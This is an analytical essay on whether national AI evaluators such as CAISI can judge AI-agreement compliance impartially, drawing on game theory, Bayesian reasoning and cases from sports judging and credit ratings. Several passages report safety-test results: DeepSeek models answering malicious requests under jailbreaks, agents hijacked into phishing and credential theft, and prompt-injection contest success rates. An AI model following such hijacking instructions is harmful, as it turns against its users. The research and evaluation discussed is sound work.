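Officials probably had a real security concern and handled it more harshly because they distrusted Anthropic, but it is impossible to say from outside how much each contributed. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might come down to a change of attitude by the company. The removal of Burns two months earlier also suggests hostility. But Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government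 also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bessent and Wiles later pushed the Commerce Department to restore access to Anthropic's models, and the controls ended on June 30, after 18 days.

Either way, an evaluator under political control may not favour every firm in its own industry. A government can want American AI to dominate the world and still want one American company to suffer. If CAISSI judged compliance under this kind of control, its treatment of firm A would depend partly on the firm's current relations with the White House. A domestic competitor might get the leniency that firm A had lost. Firm B would gain nothing, because officials who are harsh with firm A have no reason to be gentler with a Chinese company. Other states would also find the verdicts harder to interpret, since they could not assume a consistent bias.

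Firm A has a further reason to worry, because pressure on a company can change its dealings with the evaluator. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The new commitments may well improve the tests, but a government that can shut down a company's main product has a lot of influence over the terms of that company's nominally voluntary commitments.

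### Whether anyone altered a finding

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could have the center's findings "altered or muted". The June order is good evidence of muting, but there is no public evidence of alteration. None of the accounts from 2026 describes an official changing a score, rewriting a conclusion or telling a tester what to find.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is modest evidence against political control over its reporting. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released only four months earlier, a finding that an official keen to advertise American dominance would not choose to publish. But because GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, the report doesn't show how CAISI would word a damaging report on an American one.

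There is very little to examine for American models. The center's best-known conclusion about Fable became public through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have said exactly that, or they may have added reservations that the company left out. While the evaluator can't publish, companies can choose to announce only the results they like.

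Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because its staff is much smaller, or the companies may have left its findings out.

Outsiders would need to compare the testers' draft with the final version to detect an altered finding, and they have neither for most American models. Even that comparison would not reveal the mildest kind of influence. A tester who has seen two directors leave since April might choose the cautious reading of firm A's 2% unprompted, and no earlier draft would contain a different one.

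## When a verdict from an interested evaluator is credible

If testers can lean towards firm A without leaving a trace, firm B's government may decide to ignore the evaluator altogether. The argument for ignoring it runs as follows:

1. The evaluator has an interest in the outcome.
2. Its verdict leaves room for discretion.
3. Outsiders cannot check how it used that discretion.
4. Rival states should therefore not rely on the verdict.

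A biased source can be informative, and its verdict is sometimes stronger evidence than a neutral source's would be. The conclusion therefore goes too far, even though all three premises hold for many of the findings that an AI agreement would need. The strength of the evidence depends on which firm the evaluator accuses and whether anyone else can repeat the test.

### Whether an interest disqualifies the evaluator

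The premise about interests applies to almost every potential evaluator. States able to test advanced models usually have companies, customers or allies with something at stake, and firm B's government has more at stake than most. If any interest disqualified an evaluator, the agreement would have few, if any, competent inspectors.

That is a good reason not to exclude everyone with an interest, but the argument doesn't depend on excluding them. It requires only that the interest be strong enough to matter and favour a known outcome. An evaluator whose ministry wants firm A to win export orders fits that description much better than a laboratory in a country with no frontier developer.

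The conflict of interest may belong to the ministry rather than to the scientists who run the tests, many of whom surely want to get them right. But their integrity protects only the parts of a finding that they control. The American center lost two directors in four months, and officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

### How much discretion a detailed rule removes

An annex that fixed every detail of the test would leave the evaluator few chances to favour anyone, but it would have to be long. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 scored tests of six leading models and found that how safety was measured often affected the results more than the software around the model did. When a further experiment asked the same questions in open form instead of multiple choice, measured safety rose by about 5 percentage points on a test of social bias and almost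 20 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not a change in the models.

The scoring rule mattered just as much. If Gringras had used keywords instead of a language model to identify refusals, four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed. The study plan lists 29 choices that a researcher could reasonably make in more than one way. Varying nine of them gives 384 ways to analyse the data.

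These figures may not carry over to a hacking attack, since the tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Patient negotiators could also settle many of the 29 choices in an annex, which might leave the evaluator little discretion in the measurement. They would still have to decide how sure the evaluator must be before it accuses a firm. If they leave that open, the evaluator can be partial without cheating.

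### How an honest evaluator can be partial

Suppose an honest evaluator studies all the evidence and concludes that a firm has broken the rule with probability p. If it accuses the firm, there is a 1 − p chance that the accusation is false. If it clears the firm, there is a chance of p that it has missed a breach. Accusing is the less costly choice when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false accusation),

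which rearranges to

p > (cost of a false accusation) / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss).

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the evaluator's ministry thinks a false accusation against firm A, which would cost it export orders, is four times as bad as a missed breach. The threshold for firm A rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For firm B, the ministry thinks a missed breach is four times as bad as a false accusation, so the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the probability of a breach given the evidence is 0.6 for each firm, the evaluator clears A and finds B in breach.

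The evaluator is partial because it weighs the harm of a wrong verdict differently in the two cases. It has not lied, altered a score or believed anything unreasonable, and if asked for the probabilities, it would truthfully give 0.6 for both. The test logs don't show these weights, and the testers may never have written them down or even noticed that they differed.

The firm's nationality changes this evaluator's verdict only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The evaluator condemns both firms above that range and clears both below it. A 2% failure rate under a vague rule is likely to put the probability within the range, whereas an attack that works half the time probably doesn't.

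An evaluator can fairly apply different thresholds to different firms. If firm A's model has a thousand users and firm B's has a hundred million, missing a breach by B could do far more harm, so any state could accept a lower threshold for B. A fair evaluator would swap the thresholds if the firms swapped user numbers, but not if they swapped countries.

The agreement could instead set one threshold for everyone, perhaps 0.75. If the evidence supports an estimate of 0.6, the evaluator would have to clear both firms or exaggerate its estimate for B. Exaggerating is riskier than quietly choosing a convenient threshold, because other experts can challenge an estimate if they can see the evidence behind it.

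### Claims that outsiders have to take on trust

When other states can't see the evidence, they have only the evaluator's word, and economists have studied how much they could learn from it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two traditions. In one, an informed party can say anything, true or false, and in the other it can withhold information but cannot lie.

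*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) began the research on models in which people can say anything. In its model, a sender knows something and a receiver must act on it. The receiver's action affects both of them, but they want somewhat different things. Economists call the sender's messages "cheap talk" because the sender can send them without penalty and the receiver can't check them.

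Suppose, for illustration, that the severity of firm A's fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Other states want to match their response to the severity, but the evaluator always wants a response 10 points milder. If the other states believed its exact figures, the evaluator would report a fault of 60 as 50. They would learn to add 10, the evaluator would start subtracting 20, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

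A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the evaluator calls a fault "minor" if it is below 70 and "serious" if it is above. Other states respond to each word with the middle of its range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". If the fault is exactly 70, the evaluator would like a response of 60. Both responses miss that by 25 points, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "minor" for any milder fault and "serious" for any worse one, so it has no incentive to misuse the words.

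Crawford and Sobel found this pattern. The sender reports only which range the truth falls in, and under some further assumptions the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are closer. In the example, a bias of 5 points would allow three categories instead of two, and with a bias of 25 or more the evaluator could not credibly report anything. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such reports can exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem.

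The two categories are also uneven. "Minor" covers 70% of the scale, so other states learn rather little from it, while "serious" places the fault in the top 30%. An evaluator that favours firm A therefore gives more information when it criticises A than when it reassures people about it. In the model, other states know the size of the bias, but real governments would have to guess it, and firm B's government would probably overestimate it.

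### Evidence that outsiders can check

Results are much better if the sender can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but any statement must be true because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

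In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. The salesman's interest does not prevent disclosure, and the buyer needs to know what that interest is to interpret silence.

For AI evaluators, this suggests that the meaning of a missing result depends on whom the evaluator favours. Suppose the annex requires ten tests and the evaluator publishes nine. Other states should assume that the firm did badly on the missing test if the evaluator favours it, and well if the evaluator is hostile to it.

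However, the buyer in Milgrom's basic model can tell when the salesman is holding something back, while a state that doesn't know how many tests the evaluator ran cannot. Silence can also have an innocent explanation. Confidentiality may account for the American center's lack of recent reports on American models, so other governments can't safely conclude that those models failed.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An evaluator that tried an attack on firm B in 20 configurations and reported the five most damaging would be doing the same. Readers could allow for this if they knew it had tried 20. Gringras registered the main experiments publicly before running them, which lets readers compare the plan with the results.

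A claim also has to be precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. An evaluator's statement that "the attack worked in 6 of 300 attempts" is precise enough to check, but "the model withstood the attack" is more like the doctor's boast unless the agreement has defined "withstood".

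#### How much of an AI test is checkable today

Outsiders can therefore check some verdicts. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 includes margins of error and appendices on its methods, and outsiders can test the model themselves. The report also separates its data from its "overall assessment", so readers can accept the scores but dispute the conclusion that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the strongest hacking abilities of any model with public weights when it came out.

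But an evaluator can publish a lot and still withhold what outsiders need to check its verdict. DeepSeek's own data put its V4 model roughly level with American models that were about two months old. According to CAISI, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used some private tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the six-month difference comes from them. Keeping questions private is sensible, and DeepSeek had an incentive to choose flattering comparisons. But both sides had an interest in the result, and someone who doubts both can't fully settle the matter by rerunning CAISI's work.

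Special hardware might reduce this conflict between secrecy and checking. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The audit works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
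3. The program runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to digital fingerprints of that exact model and test, and a public log stores it.

Firm B could then keep its weights secret while the evaluator kept its 300 prompts secret. Other governments could still confirm that the score of six came from the agreed test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes similar protections for AI chips.

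The prototype is a long way from testing a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their audit cost about 22 times as much as running the model on an ordinary graphics processor, although they think newer hardware could reduce that to about five times. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that has used sealed environments for evaluations, so CAISI seems interested in the general problem.

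Between rival states, the harder problem is trust in the manufacturer. The prototype requires everyone to trust Amazon, and firm B's government might well refuse. The states could run the audit on several companies' hardware and let each government choose which signature to believe, but then a single faulty system could leak firm B's weights or the secret prompts. A signature can't show whether 2% is a breach, but it would stop the evaluator from quietly reporting eight successes instead of six.

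### What a biased verdict is worth

Even if the evidence stays secret, firm B's government and others might learn something from the verdict. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much. If 200 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule, an outsider starts with a 20% belief that any one of them is guilty. A neutral evaluator that detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly accuses 10% of the innocent firms would accuse 180 guilty firms and 80 innocent ones. An accusation would therefore raise the outsider's belief from 20% to 69% (180 of 260).

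The table does the same for two biased evaluators. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Evaluator | Breaches detected | Innocent firms accused | Belief in a breach after an accusation | Belief in a breach after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Hostile to firm B | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Lenient to firm A | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11.3% |

The hostile evaluator catches more breaches than the neutral one, but its accusations are much weaker evidence because it also accuses half of the innocent firms. An accusation raises the believed probability of a breach by firm B only from 20% to 32%. If the same evaluator clears B instead, the probability falls to 2.4%, slightly lower than after a neutral all-clear. This clearance is fairly strong evidence of B's innocence because the evaluator was looking for a reason to accuse B and found none.

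Leniency has the opposite effect. If an evaluator that favours firm A accuses it of a breach, belief in the breach rises from 20% to 86%, because the evaluator almost never accuses A wrongly. A clean verdict lowers that belief only to about 11%, because the evaluator misses half of the breaches. Other states could reasonably act on its criticism of A and ask for a second test when it clears A.

So rivals should not ignore all of an interested evaluator's verdicts, because doing so would discard the 86% along with the 32%.

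#### Why discounting doesn't solve everything

Outsiders won't know these rates. Suppose a third country thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be neutral or hostile to firm B. An accusation then raises the country's belief in a breach to only 44%, whereas an accusation from an evaluator known to be neutral would raise it to 69%. An honest evaluator therefore loses much of its influence just because others can't rule out hostility. The accusation also raises the country's belief that the evaluator is hostile from 50% to 69%, because a hostile evaluator accuses more often. If the evaluator keeps accusing foreign firms, people may believe it less each time, even when it is right.

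Knowing the rates would help outsiders, but it might not protect firm B. If states impose penalties whenever their belief in a breach reaches 50%, a hostile evaluator that can choose how its test works could design one that catches every breach and also flags a quarter of the innocent firms. Among 1,000 firms, it would accuse 200 guilty ones and 200 innocent ones, whereas the neutral evaluator would wrongly accuse 80. Belief after an accusation would be exactly 50%, so all 400 accused firms would face penalties. Half of them would be innocent, even though nobody had deceived the other states, which knew how the test worked and calculated the probability correctly.

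Turning to a less interested evaluator has drawbacks too. Suppose that a neutral laboratory with poor access to models detects 60% of breaches and wrongly accuses 20% of innocent firms. Its accusation raises the belief that a firm is guilty only to 43%. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a similar choice, in which a leader has a loyal adviser who knows less and a better-informed one who is more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. The paper is about political advice, not judging companies, but its result suggests that neither independence nor expertise should always be preferred.

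Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a well-informed and suitably sceptical decision-maker may not need competition, while for a naive or poorly informed one it is generally not enough. Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An American and a Chinese evaluator publishing checkable evidence about the same model would come close to meeting that condition.

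The American and British evaluators are a weaker pair in this respect. For their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST published scores from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Two teams are more likely than one to notice a technical mistake, but if both governments would like Chinese models to look dangerous or backward, their agreement does little to reassure China.

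### Which findings survive a conflict of interest

An interested evaluator's verdict is most credible when others can reproduce the test, because other states then don't have to rely on the evaluator's word. The accusation against firm B, for example, left belief in a breach at 32%. If the neutral laboratory in the table, with its 90% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, repeats the test and also finds a breach, belief rises to 81%. If it finds none, belief falls to 5%. These figures assume that the two evaluators make their mistakes independently, which would not hold if the laboratory copied a faulty setup. The first evaluator's interest still affects which firms come under suspicion, but it has much less influence on what people finally believe about them.

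Gringras's study is a small example of what this requires of an evaluator. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the testing software and was also one of the six models tested. Gringras disclosed this, scored responses automatically without showing the assessor which setup had produced them, and checked that the main result held without Opus. Gringras still calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model, and the code is available.

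Reproducibility has limits that openness cannot remove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on public AI products would miss large private uses, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research, and would not reveal how a developer trained its model. A firm could therefore pass every repeatable test on its public product while breaking a rule about something it never released.

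Findings against the evaluator's own side also remain credible. The table shows why, since an evaluator that wants to clear firm A will usually need strong evidence before accusing it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes a similar argument about foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. An adviser's bias can be useful to a leader because an unexpected recommendation is a warning that a neutral adviser could not give. For example, a leader should probably listen if a hawk advises against a war.

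CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 found that the Chinese model lagged about eight months behind American ones, which an administration seeking American dominance would like to hear. It also found that the model was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. The finding about the lag may be accurate, but a sceptical reader has more reason to accept the one about cost without checking it, because it is less welcome to the administration.

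Some findings only appear to be against interest. A report that Chinese models are catching up embarrasses a government that boasts of its lead, but it could also help an evaluator get a larger budget or help officials justify tighter export controls. A finding against an American company is not against interest if the White House has quarrelled with that company. An evaluator might also criticise a small domestic firm for a minor lapse so that it looks impartial when it later accuses a large foreign one.

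Leniency toward firm A makes an accusation against A more credible only if it makes the evaluator less likely to accuse innocent firms. The lenient evaluator's accusation is credible because it wrongly accuses only 2% of innocent firms. If it carelessly missed half of A's breaches and still accused 10% of innocent firms, its accusation would raise belief that A had committed a breach to only 56%, less than a neutral evaluator's accusation would.

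An accusation against firm B that depends on secret prompts and a strict reading of a 2% failure rate has neither kind of support. Other states would be wise to respond by testing firm B's model themselves before deciding whether to punish the firm.

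## Evidence on whether national judges favour their own side

CAISI, the American evaluator, and several groups outside the US government have tested models from the same Chinese developers, so their results can be compared. The best case to start with is CAISI's report on DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025. But national AI evaluators have issued very few verdicts so far, and most of what we know about national partiality comes from older fields, where researchers could compare many decisions by judges of different nationalities.

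### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, a revision called R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

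The biggest difference was in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

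DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim is much broader than the tests, which covered one Chinese company.

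Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models with few restrictions, so has a stake in the reputation of open models, but some of the criticisms are still good. Hartford thinks the report's national security warnings blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the published weights on your own computer, which doesn't. CAISI also used private benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun, and it didn't test American models for American bias. The last point seems to me the strongest, because CAISI's mandate directed it to examine bias on one side only.

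Other criticisms are weaker. Hartford complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but CAISI included gpt-oss, which is open and resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. One model is a small sample, though, and CAISI could have added Meta's Llama. Hartford also objects to a claim about cost per token (a small unit of text that developers charge for), but CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance. As Hartford says, the report found no backdoor or spyware, but CAISI based its warnings on weak safeguards and censorship, which a model can have without either.

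Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* notes that CAISI's tests left out DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week. CAISI can hardly be blamed for the omission, since no one can run 19 benchmarks on a model in a day or two.

The choice of American companies matters more. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two developers that then had agreements with CAISI. CAISI was therefore comparing a foreign company with its own partners, whose products it had helped to secure, though it may have chosen their models simply because they were among the best.

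### What other testers found

Tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies, support the finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2025, it scored how well models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, resisted 31 jailbreak methods. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

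In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in Qatar on more than 120 models. For resistance to jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8, GPT-5 scored 90.2, Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, and Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 98 and 99. The average of the two American scores is about 43 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's score but about 4 points lower than Qwen3.5's. Qwen3.5 came out after CAISI's report, so CAISI couldn't have included it, but the example shows how much a comparison between countries depends on which companies represent them.

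American models also differ a great deal from each other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't deliberately target Chinese models or spare American ones. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate for any model in the contest, including the Chinese ones. The rate for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from Moonshot, was 4.8%.

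This contest wasn't fully independent of the American evaluator, because staff of CAISI, AISI and several developers co-wrote the paper on it. Test conditions also differed between models, as the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most but left it on in a few, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. Still, CAISI's staff co-wrote a paper that puts an American model last, which is some evidence that they don't avoid every result that embarrasses an American firm. On jailbreaks, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found more than a hundredfold difference in the strength of safeguards among four leading American models.

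Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who tested 22 models at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance for *ForesightSafety Bench*, reached a rather different conclusion about DeepSeek. They ranked the Claude series as the safest, but put DeepSeek level with the GPT series or close to it. The American and Chinese results look like what national partiality would produce, but Tong and colleagues also tested a newer DeepSeek model, V3.2, and covered 94 kinds of risk, many of them unrelated to jailbreaks. They also reported a result unfavourable to DeepSeek, that a version of V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary one.

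The choice of which risks to test can change which model ranks first, even when nobody is biased. *DeepSight* (2026) compared the safety of 14 models across nine kinds of risk. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 73.6% and GPT-5.2 at 73.1%, but no model led on more than two kinds of risk. An evaluator choosing three of the nine could have ranked any of several companies first.

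#### Later American reports

CAISI's later reports contain several results that favour Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which an evaluator trying to make GLM-5.2 look bad would be unlikely to do, because the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

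CAISI (2026) committed in advance to a set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to check that it had set up the model correctly. The cost comparison with GPT-5.4 mini shows why advance commitment matters. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator that reported only the two benchmarks on which V4 cost more could have used accurate figures to make it look like the more expensive model.

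CAISI's safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report also used different setups for American and Chinese models, which would matter a great deal in a compliance case. The American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while CAISI ran the Chinese models from their published weights on its own servers, without such filters. It didn't test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek offer. CAISI disclosed all this and warned that tests of those services might give different results. Its method suits a company thinking of hosting GLM-5.2 itself, but it would be unfair to use the same figures to decide whether Z.ai or OpenAI takes better care of its customers.

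I think the large gap in safeguards in the DeepSeek report was real, and that any partiality lay in the choice of questions and comparison models and in how politicians presented the results. Lenient or strict grading can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%, though it might explain one between 2% and 3%.

### Telling partiality from a real difference

If CAISSI tests firm A's and firm B's models and finds more failures in B's, B's model may be worse, or CAISSI may be partial. We can't tell which from its results alone. The solution is to have several evaluators judge the same material.

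For example, three evaluators count the failures in the same 300 responses from each model. The first is from firm A's country, the second from firm B's, and the third from a country without a frontier developer. The numbers are invented.

| Evaluator | Failures by firm A | Failures by firm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's country | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| From B's country | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| From a third country | 5 | 8 | 3 |

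All three evaluators agree that firm B's model is worse, so there is probably a real difference. But the two interested evaluators differ by 3 on the gap, and that can't come from the models, because everyone graded the same responses. If the third country is neutral, the evaluator from A's country added 2 to the gap and the one from B's country took 1 away. With counts this small, the differences could also be chance, and the evaluators would have to repeat the exercise with many more responses to rule that out.

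Hiding the firms' names from graders would help to find the cause. If graders from A's country are harsher on firm B when they can see which firm's model wrote a response, but equally strict with both firms when they can't, knowing the firm's nationality changes their grading. Graders might still guess the firm, because models have recognisable styles. Neither method reveals partiality in choosing the 300 prompts, so the evaluators would have to agree on the test beforehand. They would also need to test comparable products, running both models with their developers' filters or both without.

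No pair of rival national evaluators appears to have published such a comparison. Sports federations have produced this kind of data for decades, because their judges come from different countries and all score the same performance.

### Winter sports

*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lobbying Implications for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compares each judge's score for an athlete in elite figure skating and ski jumping with the scores the rest of the panel gave the same performance. This rules out the possibility that judges scored athletes from their own country higher simply because those athletes performed better that day.

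Judges in both sports gave higher scores to athletes from their own country than the other judges did. Judges seemed to vary the size of this bias with the stakes, the level of scrutiny and the subjectivity of what they were scoring. An AI evaluator might likewise count successful attacks scrupulously but be much less careful when deciding whether a model "withstood" them.

When a ski jumping judge favoured an athlete from their own country, the other judges partly made up for it by marking that athlete lower. In figure skating, the other judges instead traded votes and scored in blocs. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that the head of the French skating federation had pressured her to favour the Russian pair, and the organisers later gave the Canadian pair a second gold medal.

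Zitzewitz links this to how judges are selected. In ski jumping, an international body chose the Olympic judges, and those who had been more biased were less likely to be selected. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges, and those who had been more biased were more likely to be selected. A federation that wants medals has a reason to send a judge who will help its skaters, and judges who want to go to the Olympics can see that favouring their own side improves their chances.

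The comparison covers only two sports, and they differ in other ways. For instance, much of a ski jumper's result comes from measured distance, so judges have less influence over it. But the pattern is what one would expect from career incentives, and it is worrying for AI because national governments choose the heads of all the national AI evaluators, as the skating federations chose their judges.

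Dropping the highest and lowest scores, a popular remedy in sports, limits a biased judge's influence but doesn't remove it. Ski jumping does this with five style judges. Suppose four of them give 18, 18, 18.5 and 18.5, and the fifth, the athlete's compatriot, thinks the jump deserves 18. If the compatriot gives 18, the middle three scores add up to 54.5. If the compatriot gives 19.5 instead, that score is dropped, but the middle three become 18, 18.5 and 18.5, which add up to 55. Exaggerating by 1.5 points has gained the athlete 0.5. Zitzewitz argues that ski jumping and figure skating both dropped too many scores, which wasted honest judges' information and may have encouraged skating judges to trade votes, since a judge acting alone could achieve so little.

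After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score, hoping that judges would find corrupt bargains harder to keep if nobody could check their votes. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) found that skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the change. The Union went back to publishing judges' names with their scores in 2016. This experience is a reason for a multinational AI panel to publish how each member voted, although members who fear punishment at home could reasonably object.

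### Sovereign credit ratings

Judges not chosen by a government can also favour their own side. Credit rating agencies, which are mostly private companies, estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. When the borrower is a country, the agency has to weigh published debt and growth figures against factors that are harder to measure, such as political stability.

In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, Andreas Fuchs and Kai Gehring (2017) compared ratings from nine agencies based in six countries. After accounting for economic and political conditions, they found that an agency rates its home country, and countries with close ties to it, higher than other agencies do. The bias grew after the global financial crisis began, and it followed economic and cultural ties more than geopolitical ones.

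Most of the variation in ratings still came from the condition of the countries. But a small bias can matter when a country is close to a boundary between ratings, just as it can when a firm has a 2% failure rate and the limit is 1%.

Individual disagreements can be much larger. In July 2010 the Chinese agency Dagong rated China's local-currency debt AA+ and the United States AA, one step lower. The American agency Standard & Poor's then rated the United States AAA, four steps above China's A+. So the agencies differed by five steps on how the two countries compared. We can't tell how much of this gap came from partiality, because people can honestly disagree about how risky American debt is. Standard & Poor's itself removed the American AAA rating in August 2011, which angered the US government.

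If cultural closeness affects private analysts, taking an AI evaluator out of a ministry wouldn't remove all of its partiality, because its staff would still know their own country's companies better and perhaps trust them more. An evaluator from a third country wouldn't automatically be neutral either. A British or Canadian evaluator has no reason to promote American companies as such, but its staff share a language, and often former employers, with those companies' employees.

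### American dumping cases

The closest institutional parallel to CAISI is also in the Commerce Department. When American companies complain that a foreign competitor is "dumping" a product, the department judges whether it is. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than the product costs to make. If American officials find that a foreign company has done this, and that the dumping has hurt an American industry, the United States can impose an extra duty.

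Until 1980 the Treasury decided whether dumping had taken place and how large it was. Many in Congress thought it was too lenient. In 1971, for example, the Treasury had found that Japanese companies were dumping televisions, but years later it still hadn't collected most of the duties. In January 1980 the job went to the Commerce Department, whose natural constituency is American business. The International Trade Commission, an independent body of six members, no more than three from the same party, continued to decide whether imports had injured an industry.

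The Commerce Department has since found dumping in the great majority of the investigations it has completed. Bruce Blonigen's *Evolving Discretionary Practices of U.S. Antidumping Activity* (2006) found that the average dumping margin, the gap between the fair price and the actual one, rose from about 15% in the early 1980s to over 60% by 2000. Changes in the law explained little of this increase, which came mostly from discretionary choices that officials made more often over time and in ways that raised the margin further.

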